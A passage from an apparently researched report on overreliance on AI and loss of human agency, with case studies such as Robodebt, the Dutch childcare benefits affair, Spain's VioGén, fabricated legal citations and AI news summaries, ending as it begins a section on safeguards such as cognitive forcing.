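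The instructor's overreliance on ChatGPT took agency away from his students. They had to prove that they had written their own work to someone who had already accepted ChatGPT's output as evidence that they had not. The one admission shows that his suspicion was not absurd, but it did not make the test more reliable. He could have asked each student to explain her essay or show earlier drafts, which would have given honest students a way to answer the accusation.

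Placement software can limit a pupil's options. If it puts a 12-year-old in a lower mathematics set, she may never be taught the material she would need to move up. Her later results will then seem to confirm the placement, so she and her parents need to be able to challenge it early.

### How age changes the judgment

The Brookings study treats pupils and professionals differently mainly because professionals mostly use AI to speed up work they already know how to do, while pupils are still learning the skills they hand over to it. In the Chinese data, pupils in lower secondary school lost 24 per cent and older pupils lost 17 per cent, while undergraduates in the essay experiment gained from AI. But these studies differ in much more than age, and none gave children and adults the same tool under the same conditions.

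Age is partly a proxy for what a person already knows. A 50-year-old who starts Spanish with a chatbot can miss the practice she needs, as a child can and as programmers new to a code library did. Unlike a child, though, she has learned how to study, and she can decide that she would rather have translations than learn the language, which is a reasonable use of her autonomy.

A seven-year-old who lets AI read everything aloud cannot make an informed choice about whether to learn to read, because he does not know what reading would let him do. Adults who restrict his use of AI reduce his freedom now to give him more later. The case for restriction weakens as pupils get older. A 16-year-old can understand why she should write her own essays, and she also needs practice in deciding when to use AI, which a complete ban would deny her.

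### Is education as exposed as health care?

The evidence suggests that education is highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI, although other sectors stand out in the expert survey's headline results. A randomised experiment found harm from a chatbot that gave answers, and pupils use such chatbots widely. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) describes a RAND survey from December 2025 in which 62 per cent of American students used AI for homework and 67 per cent agreed that using it for schoolwork harms critical thinking.

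A sector score cannot show that the same chatbot may be useful in a supervised lesson and harmful that evening, when a pupil asks it for the answers. The evidence on loss of agency is much more limited, mainly surveys of students' worries and individual cases such as the one in Texas.

A score for the education sector may also miss much of the eventual damage, which can occur after pupils leave school and work in other sectors. Someone who never learned to work through a calculation may later have to check an AI's figures in a hospital or a benefits office. If she misses an error, the harm will count against health care or public administration, even though she lost the chance to learn the skill at school.

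## Public administration

Benefit claimants cannot take their claims to a rival welfare office, and the government's decisions about them have legal force. A welfare department can declare that someone owes it money and deduct the sum from her next payment, while a company would usually have to persuade a court first. In return for this power, the law in many countries requires officials to give reasons, so that people know what to dispute and courts can tell whether a decision was lawful. Officials can hardly meet this requirement by citing a high score from an AI system if they don't know what produced it.

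In public administration, loss of agency falls mainly on the people affected by decisions, who did not choose the system. A benefits officer can rely too much on software for years and keep her salary, while claimants lose the money they need for rent. One panelist in the survey by Saeri and colleagues wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". In education, by contrast, the pupil who relies too much on a chatbot is usually the one who fails the exam.

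### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts that it had no lawful basis to claim. The scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. It worked in four steps:

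1. A computer compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that a person had reported to the welfare office each fortnight.
2. If the two did not match, the welfare office asked her to explain the difference, sometimes years afterwards.
3. If she did not reply, or no longer had her payslips, the computer spread her yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights.
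4. It recalculated her benefit as if she had really earned that average, and the government demanded the difference.

An example with invented figures shows how averaging income over a year created false debts. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student earns nothing in the first half of the tax year and correctly receives the full $600. She then graduates, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be only $175, so the computer calculates that she was overpaid $425 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She gets a bill for $5,525, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

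Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed people had stable earnings throughout the year. This is often untrue of benefit claimants, many of whom work irregular hours. Students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the Australian tax year runs from July to June, splitting the academic year in half.

Before Robodebt, officers investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for records. The scheme passed this work to recipients, who had to prove that they did not owe the money. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter could end up with a debt without any official reviewing the case.

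Recipients could appeal, and the appeals body often agreed with them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that many first-level tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. The government did not challenge these decisions or apply them to other people's debts, so each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the faulty rule stayed in place for everyone else.

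The government's own lawyers had also warned officials in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Holmes found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in making sure the scheme was legal. In the preface to her report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she writes that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

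Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 per person, and many of those people lived below the poverty line. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

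The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. Field reports in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that it has since cancelled or repaid most of the debts. A class action won A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Repayment came too late for people who had already borrowed money or sold belongings to pay a false debt.

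Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, which shows that this kind of harm does not require advanced AI. It needs only an organisation that uses a computer to apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people and ignores their objections. A law that covered only machine learning would not have stopped Robodebt. A better model might have produced fewer false debts, but the people who still received one would have had the same trouble getting it corrected.

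Advanced AI can nevertheless extend the harm to decisions that depend on personal accounts. The Australian government could automate its debt notices because income is a number that software can average. That method would not work on an asylum seeker's account of why he fled, but a language model can summarise it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm, but a strict legal rule probably caused more of the harm. The authority paid working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and keep proof that they had paid it. If a parent could not account for the full amount, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit, so a family that had received €8,000 and could not document €200 might have to repay all €8,000. If officials also decided that the parents had acted with intent or gross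 negligence, they refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

From 2013, officials used a risk model to help select which applications to examine. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had labelled correct or incorrect, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

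Unlike Robodebt, this process put a person between the score and the decision. But officials who received a high-scoring application did not learn why the model had picked it. They knew only that it was suspicious and had to look for something wrong. If a receipt was missing, the all-or-nothing rule determined the outcome. Parents who went to court fared little better, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

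In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* after questioning ministers and senior officials. It found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the next month. The state has recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims. It promised each of them at least €30,000, cancelled debts and offered further compensation to those who had lost more, though many waited years for a final settlement.

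The model does not explain all of these cases, because officials also pursued whole groups of parents when they suspected a particular childcare agency of fraud. Without the model, the tax authority would have investigated a different set of families, perhaps with less discrimination, but it would still have ruined those who could not find a receipt. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the penalty would have been just as disproportionate.

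### Experiments with officials

The two scandals suggest two explanations for why officials accept bad advice from software. They may trust machines too much, or they may accept advice that fits what they already believe about the people concerned. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call the second tendency selective adherence, and they tested both explanations in three Dutch experiments. An early version of their paper (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports the first two experiments, and the 2023 journal version adds the third.

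Participants judging teachers saw a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about them. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

The second experiment, with 904 people, replicated this result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Even a neutral algorithm could therefore contribute to unfair decisions if officials acted on its warnings about one group and dismissed those about another.

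The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the childcare affair had brought down the government, and they suspect that the scandal had made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out other explanations. Civil servants may be better than the general public at this kind of judgment, or more careful when they know researchers are watching.

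The Dutch experiments found no automation bias, but they also leave open whether people rely too much on algorithms. They compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert, so someone who accepted every recommendation from either would show no automation bias despite relying far too much on both. Skitka's flight simulation instead compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Participants in the Dutch experiments also had no queue of claimants and no manager who expected them to agree with the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

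Friso Selten and colleagues found a related pattern in a 2023 experiment with Dutch police officers, who trusted AI recommendations more when these matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not change this. An officer who accepts only advice she already agrees with is unlikely to follow the AI blindly, but she also benefits little from it because it never leads her to correct a mistake. These few experiments do not establish how officials behave in general, but they give departments reason to check which recommendations their staff accept and whom these concern, as well as how many they accept.

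In their later article *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on how citizens experience decisions made with algorithms. Experiments on officials cannot show this, because an official might weigh an algorithm's score perfectly and still send the claimant a letter she cannot understand or answer.

### VioGén and the risk of domestic violence

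Spain has one of the longest records of officials using a risk score in life-and-death decisions. Since 2007, Spanish police have used VioGén, a program that estimates how likely a victim of domestic violence is to suffer further abuse. An officer enters her answers to a series of questions, and the software returns a risk level. That level helps determine what protection she gets, such as how closely the police follow her case. Judges may also see it when they consider a restraining order.

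Police officers can overrule the software's score, but officials told The New York Times that they accept it about 95 per cent of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). The same figure appears in a 2014 study that reframe Tech cites, so police behaviour may have changed little in a decade. That rate alone does not prove overreliance. Officers may have little other information, since the score is based on what they have just entered themselves. However, they have also met the woman, so they may have noticed things that the score does not reflect.

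The New York Times also found that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received a score of negligible or low risk. This is disturbing, but scores can be informative even if most of the women killed had low ones, because murder is rare and the low-risk group is large. If, for example, 90 per cent of women received one of these two scores, the other 43 deaths would mean that women with higher scores were about seven times as likely to be killed. Reports of further abuse do rise between the two lowest scores, from 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk to 14 per cent of those rated at low risk.

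Treating a low risk score as a sign of safety is dangerous. One in seven women in the low-risk group reported being harmed again, and an officer who knew this would be unlikely to send such a woman home without a plan. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low score altogether. They argue that going to the police is itself dangerous, because an abuser may see it as a challenge. AlgorithmWatch adds that few police officers have training in gender-based violence and that some officers without it rely on the software blindly.

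A higher risk score does not guarantee protection. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who wanted to change the locks on her home. Her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key, and she died in the fire that followed. This could have happened without any officer overrelying on the score, since a "medium" rating was already a warning. She still needed someone to provide or pay for a new lock.

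Most critics do not want to abolish VioGén. According to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40 to about 15 per cent of gender violence cases while police were using it. Other changes in policing and the courts may explain part of that fall. Outsiders have struggled to check this because the government did not accept an offer from Eticas (2024), which audits algorithms, to examine the system from the inside. Eticas instead ran an external study with a foundation that supports survivors. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul, as The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported.

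The government could test whether police rely too much on VioGén by studying the 5 per cent of cases in which officers overruled it, to see whether those women were in more danger than their scores indicated. It could also have experienced officers assess a sample of case files without seeing the scores, then compare both their assessments and VioGén's with what happened later. If the officers noticed dangers that the software had missed, a 95 per cent acceptance rate would be much too high.

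### Language models in government

Governments have started using language models to cut contracts, draft rules and process claims. In each of the best-known cases, officials say that people make the final decisions, but outsiders have little evidence of how carefully those people decide.

In June 2025, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation.

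The engineer has acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the tool had marked and the department later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department says that its own staff reviewed contracts before ending them. Although the tool's errors are well established, it is unclear how much it influenced any particular cancellation, since a reviewer might have rejected the gene-sequencing contract without it. To judge the department's claim, an auditor would need to know how long reviewers spent on each contract and how many of the tool's suggestions they turned down.

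In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft regulations, and that staff had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. A mistake in a safety rule could affect far more people than a wrongly cancelled contract. The public has some protection because US departments must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect. An airline or a pilots' union may well find an error at that stage, but a missing safeguard is harder to spot than a false sentence. Staff who did not work out the rule themselves may also find it harder to tell which objections are sound.

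Individual claims have less protection of this kind because nobody publishes them for comment. The best-documented example is the Home Office's use of AI tools in asylum cases, including one that summarises interviews. The ministry published the results of its own pilot in 2025. The summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the ministry removed these from the pilot.

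Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts later checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries. If the tool still made mistakes at the pilot's rate, about 900 of every 10,000 summaries would be faulty, and experts would check about three of those. Caseworkers would have to catch the rest by reading the transcripts, which takes up the time the summaries were meant to save. The tool may well have improved since the pilot. The Home Office could show this by publishing a current error rate and the number of errors that caseworkers find themselves.

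### Human discretion is slow and biased too

Proposals to keep software out of administrative decisions need to account for how inconsistently officials can decide without it. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared American immigration judges who heard similar cases. At the court in Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Applicants had a hearing before a human judge, but the outcome depended largely on which judge heard the case.

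Officials' prejudices can also enter a decision through the software. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, police in that region of Spain use their own domestic violence questionnaire, in which the officer decides whether a man is very jealous and whether he comes from "a different culture to the western one". The score looks like a calculation, but it partly reflects the officer's opinion of a foreigner. Having the same officer review the score would not correct for that prejudice.

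Delay does harm as well. A claimant who waits six months for a careful decision may lose her home, and an asylum seeker may be unable to work during that time. If software lets an office settle simple claims in a day, it can give people back some control of their lives and leave officers more time for difficult cases. An office could get much of this benefit at little risk by letting software approve claims but not refuse them. The office would then pay some people who were not entitled, and would have to decide how much wrongful payment it could accept.

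Software also has the advantage that outsiders can test it, provided the government gives them access. An auditor can change an applicant's nationality, run the same file again and see whether the score changes. Auditors cannot repeat an official's decision in this way. The Dutch regulator could identify nationality in the risk model because its use was recorded, whereas a caseworker who distrusted foreign names would probably have left no record of it.

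The main counterargument is scale. A prejudiced officer harms the people on her own caseload, and another officer may treat claimants better. Robodebt applied the same mistake to everyone across the country whose income varied. Officials who decide separately make inconsistent mistakes, which is unfair, but their disagreements can alert a manager that something is wrong. A program that decides every case the same way produces no such disagreements, and its consistency may be mistaken for fairness.

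Neither record supports leaving decisions entirely to officials or to software. Speed should probably count for more where the facts are simple and the office can easily reverse a mistake. When a decision depends on someone's credibility or could make them lose their home, the case for an official who has time to listen is much stronger, even though some officials will listen badly.

### Why experts rate the sector lower

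Despite these scandals, the experts in the Delphi survey rated public administration as less vulnerable than most sectors to most risks. Neither Saeri and colleagues nor Hung and colleagues explain why, but the survey contains some clues.

The most important uncertainty is whose losses the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues asked about actors separately from sectors, and affected people received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. One panelist objected that the survey did not distinguish clearly enough between an organisation and the people it makes decisions about. In the panelist's example, a bank is highly vulnerable to a biased AI system, but the person denied a loan is extremely vulnerable. The same distinction applies to a welfare department and its claimants. Robodebt embarrassed the Australian government and cost it money, but the department still exists, so readers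 could infer little about the danger to claimants from a moderate rating for the department.

The experts may also be right that government is less exposed overall, since it includes fire services, water inspectors and city councils, most of which do not run anything like Robodebt. Public scandals may make the sector look worse than others because outsiders can investigate it more thoroughly. Holmes obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Australian government and heard 115 witnesses. An insurer that wrongly refused thousands of claims might settle a lawsuit without ever having to disclose that much.

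Some experts may have assumed that governments already face stricter rules on AI. Governments do receive more attention. Hung and colleagues found that 392 of 684 US federal documents on AI mention public administration, and 269 of those discuss it in some detail. But much of this attention goes to risks other than loss of human agency, such as security. Only 64 of the 684 documents mention loss of human agency, and only 16 set out detailed measures against it.

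## Finance, law, media and national security

The Delphi panel gave its highest overall ratings to information, finance and national security. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports study co-author Peter Slattery's explanation for these ratings. The concerns for information are false content, manipulation and lost privacy. The main concerns for national security are cyberattacks, weapons and surveillance, and those for finance include fraud, market manipulation and system failures. His reported explanation includes neither overreliance nor loss of agency.

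However, attacks cannot account for all 17 of the risks on which finance got a median of 5. Only four of the 24 risks are mainly about attacks: disinformation; fraud; cyberattacks and weapons; and weaknesses in AI systems that attackers can exploit. Finance therefore got a 5 on at least 13 of the other 20. Overreliance and loss of agency could still both be among the seven risks on which it scored lower. Evidence from banks, courts, newsrooms and military experiments can help fill this gap.

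### Credit decisions

A customer who doesn't know why a bank refused her a loan or gave her a low credit limit can't tell whether to correct a mistake, pay off a debt or complain, even if the decision was statistically sound. In 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and in 2021 found no unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, but criticised the lack of transparency.

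US law requires lenders to tell applicants the main reasons they were refused. This helps someone whose file contains another person's debt. It does less for a recent immigrant whose refusal letter correctly says that she has too little credit history. Even with that explanation, she still needs a lender who will look at her bank records from abroad. In the EU, a 2023 court ruling extended the legal protections against automated decisions to some credit scores.

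AI does not yet make most of these decisions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes the use of AI in credit risk management as still at an early stage, although some lenders use it to screen applicants, score them and set prices. Insurers already use it widely to set prices and decide whom to cover. About half the financial firms that answered a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey covered every use of AI, from fraud detection to writing code, so it does not measure how well lenders understand the AI they use for credit decisions. But a loan officer can hardly explain a score to a customer if nobody at the bank understands the model that produced it.

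AI can also help people get loans they would otherwise be refused. A lender that can analyse years of rent payments may accept someone whom a conventional score would reject. The same machinery can "widen inclusion and sharpen exclusion", according to a report by two professional bodies quoted in *70% of financial services leaders says AI prevents greatest risk to sector* (Jones, 2026).

### When many firms use the same model

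If a bank wrongly refuses a customer a loan, she can apply to another, but this helps only if the second bank might judge her differently. Suppose every lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants, and 100,000 such applicants each try three lenders. All three will refuse about 100 applicants if the lenders' mistakes are independent, but 10,000 if the lenders use the same model and data.

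Each lender's error rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so no lender could discover the problem by testing its own model. Real lenders fall between these two cases, since they use different data and accept different levels of risk. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even when that algorithm is more accurate than what each firm used before.

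The same mechanism could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England warns that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. AI trading programs could also take similar positions and then all sell at once, worsening a fall in prices. Something like this happened without modern AI in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar computerised strategies lost heavily within days while the wider stock market hardly moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later argued that one fund had probably sold in a hurry, which pushed down the prices of shares the others also held and led them to sell too.

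So far, regulators have described this mostly as a future danger. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise quickly. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) adds that the Bank is working on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would start to herd.

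Firms that build different models may still depend on the same suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, examined the industry's reliance on a few critical AI providers and how hard they would be to replace. QA Financial's *G20 finance body warns of deepening software risks* quotes the board's finding that firms made "apparently limited use" of generative AI for critical functions. Dependence on a shared provider is a different problem from shared errors of judgment, because if the provider fails, a bank may lose a service even if it never relied on a wrong answer.

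The ESRB (2025), the EU body that monitors system-wide financial risks, lists overreliance on AI as a concern, alongside errors that are hard to detect and difficulties with oversight. In a University of Cambridge survey reported by Computer Weekly, 70 per cent of regulators considered unreliable AI output a top risk, and 80 per cent named data privacy. According to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, the Bank of England reported a significant increase in AI-related risk in July 2026 and attributed it to cyber and operational vulnerabilities. These official assessments fit Slattery's explanation fairly well, with attacks as the more urgent concern.

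Shared-model risk is also hard to classify as overreliance, because each bank may test its model carefully, find it better than the alternatives and give its advice the right weight. The danger arises when all the banks use the same model, and only someone who can compare the banks, such as a regulator, can detect it.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers provide the clearest examples of overreliance, because they can usually check within minutes whether a case exists. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. By November 2025, it listed more than 500 decisions, and Charlotin was finding two or three new ones a day. At that rate, the total would have passed 1,000 by the summer of 2026.

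The database counts only fabrications that a court noticed and discussed, so the true number is higher. Some of the growth may reflect judges and opponents looking harder. Many of the people responsible were members of the public representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case or have access to a legal database.

In 2025, lawyers at Butler Snow, a large American law firm, were defending Alabama's former prisons chief against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner who said officials had failed to protect him from repeated stabbings. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support points in a colleague's draft and added them without checking that they were real. Johnson's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. Reeves admitted what he had done and apologised. Lack of knowledge does not explain the error. The firm had rules on using AI for legal research,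 and Reeves had not followed them.

In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves and two colleagues whose names were on the filings, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give the ruling to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She decided against a fine, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many similar cases.

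In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received a false confirmation. The case made headlines around the world, which gave lawyers ample warning, but they still have to check each citation to find the false ones. Suppose an AI system invents one citation in 200. A lawyer who checks them all will usually find nothing wrong, and may conclude that checking wastes time. If she stops, a filing with 20 citations has almost a one in ten chance of containing an invented case.

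Each time she files unchecked citations and nobody complains, she also gets a misleading reason to trust the system. Students in Jones's experiments similarly followed a chatbot after it had been right four times. Working in a team can make this worse, because the lawyer who signs a document may assume that whoever drafted it checked it.

It is easier to confirm that a cited case exists than that it supports the claim. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested AI research tools from the main legal publishers and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. Newer tools may do much better, but a lawyer can catch this kind of error only by reading the case, which takes much of the time the AI was meant to save.

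Consultants make the same mistakes. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. The report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge in the Robodebt court case. Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work. Christopher Rudge, an academic, spotted the errors after the government had published the report. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations, but a client should not need outsiders to check the expert advice it pays for.

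### Newsrooms and AI summaries

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. The list credited real authors, including Isabel Allende, with novels they had never written. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to compile the list and admitted that he had not checked the results. He had written it for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also printed it.

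Several people could have caught the mistake with a quick search, but each organisation seems to have relied on the one before it. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement. The paper had recently lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts, so it had fewer people to check its content. Buscaglia relied too much on AI, and the newspapers relied too much on a supplier. They could have printed false information from a careless writer without AI, but AI made it easier for one person to produce a convincing list of books without reading any of them.

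Readers have begun to rely on AI in place of news sources. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Pew did not assign the summaries at random, and Google may show them more often for questions that a short answer can settle, such as the boiling point of water, where users lose nothing by not visiting a website.

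For news, leaving the choice of sources to AI matters more. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent. The assistants have changed since then, so error rates may now be lower.

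Even accurate summaries shift some power away from readers. A reader with ten search results can choose a newspaper she trusts or compare two that disagree. When she reads a summary instead, the AI system has already chosen which sources to use and how much weight to give each. She can still click on the links, but the Pew figures suggest that few people do. If publishers lose enough visitors to go out of business, even readers who click will have fewer sources to choose from.

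### Military judgment

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, then saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn found that the people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people switched their answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The study measured what people already knew and did not train anyone, so it does not establish that a short introduction to AI would make a wary officer too trusting. People with a little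 knowledge may have differed from the others in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes harmed nobody.

In another 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, asked people to make decisions in a simulated drone strike. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot or on-screen adviser then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Participants were unsure of their own memory, so they might reasonably have expected the random advice to be informative.

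The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely on AI more. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles about treating imaginary aliens, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which forms of AI help worked best, and people who tended to overrely used the help differently from those who did not. Time pressure did not make the medical experts who estimated tumour cells switch to a worse answer more often.

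The people in these experiments could have thought harder or longer, but an officer with 20 seconds and a single screen may have no way to check a recommendation, even if she doubts it. In that case, her commanders have left her little real power over the decision, and blaming her for overreliance would overlook their role. The experiments show that people can defer to bad advice even about killing. They don't measure how often soldiers do so, and armed forces rarely publish data that would show it.

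### Are hotels, restaurants and farms safer?

Saeri and colleagues attribute the low ratings of hotels, restaurants and farms to low use of AI, and business surveys broadly support this explanation. Hung and colleagues cite a 2025 OECD finding that small and medium-sized businesses in accommodation and food services tend to adopt AI less than those in technology and professional services. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share was above 60 per cent in information and communication.

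But such surveys rely on businesses to report what they use, and a business can depend heavily on automation without thinking of it as AI. Eurostat's survey also leaves out farms. Many American farmers steer their tractors by satellite, and when a solar storm disrupted the signals in May 2024, some had to stop during planting. They could still steer by hand, but crooked rows would have caused problems later for other machines that had to follow the same lines. The storm showed how disruptive it can be to lose a machine that normally works, though the guidance systems were not necessarily AI.

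Adoption figures are an even weaker guide to the position of workers. Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work. An OECD survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, published in 2025, found some form of it at 90 per cent of the American firms, 79 per cent of the European ones and 40 per cent of the Japanese ones. These figures are far higher than those for AI because they include simple tools, such as software that draws up rotas. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but 28 per cent worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent that they could not easily follow the software's logic.

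Hotel work shows how much control workers can lose to even a basic system. In 2018, Juliana Feliciano Reyes of the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported on housekeepers at a Marriott hotel who used to get a list of rooms in the morning and choose the order in which to clean them. An app had begun telling them which room to clean next, and some complained that it sent them back and forth across the hotel with heavy carts. Guests may have got their rooms sooner, but the housekeepers lost one of the few decisions their job allowed them. This was not overreliance, since they had no say in whether to follow the app.

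Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old food courier for the delivery company Glovo, died in a road accident while working in Florence in October 2022. The next day, Glovo sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. Italy's data protection authority investigated and in November 2024 fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary €5 million for mishandling the data of more than 35,000 couriers, including through automated decisions about their work.

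Galassi's job would probably fall under transport in the Delphi survey, although restaurants depend on couriers like him. The survey's low rating for hotels and restaurants may be right for their owners, who could mostly go back to paper rotas and telephone bookings within a few days. Housekeepers and couriers whose next task, pay or job depends on the software can't switch it off and have much more to lose.

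## Which safeguards work, and how to test them

Teaching hotel housekeepers to question AI advice would not help them while an app decides which room they clean next. They need a say in the order of their work. Each safeguard suits a particular problem and has its own cost, so an organisation should decide how it will measure success before it introduces one:

| Problem | Safeguards | What to measure | Main cost |
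|---|---|---|---|
| Users accept wrong advice | First answers, explanations, displayed uncertainty, training | All wrong decisions, with and without the safeguard | Time, and more rejection of good advice |
| Users lose a skill or never acquire it | Regular practice without AI | Unaided performance, against a comparison group | Time, or more mistakes during practice |
| Affected people cannot steer or contest a decision | Rights to refuse, to get reasons and to appeal | How many people use each right, and how many wrong decisions it corrects | Staff with the time and authority to reopen cases |

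Researchers have run far more experiments on overreliance than on the other two problems.

### Making users answer first

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid acting on a first impression. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how researchers applied this idea to AI as "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. One version hides the AI's advice until users have given their own answer.

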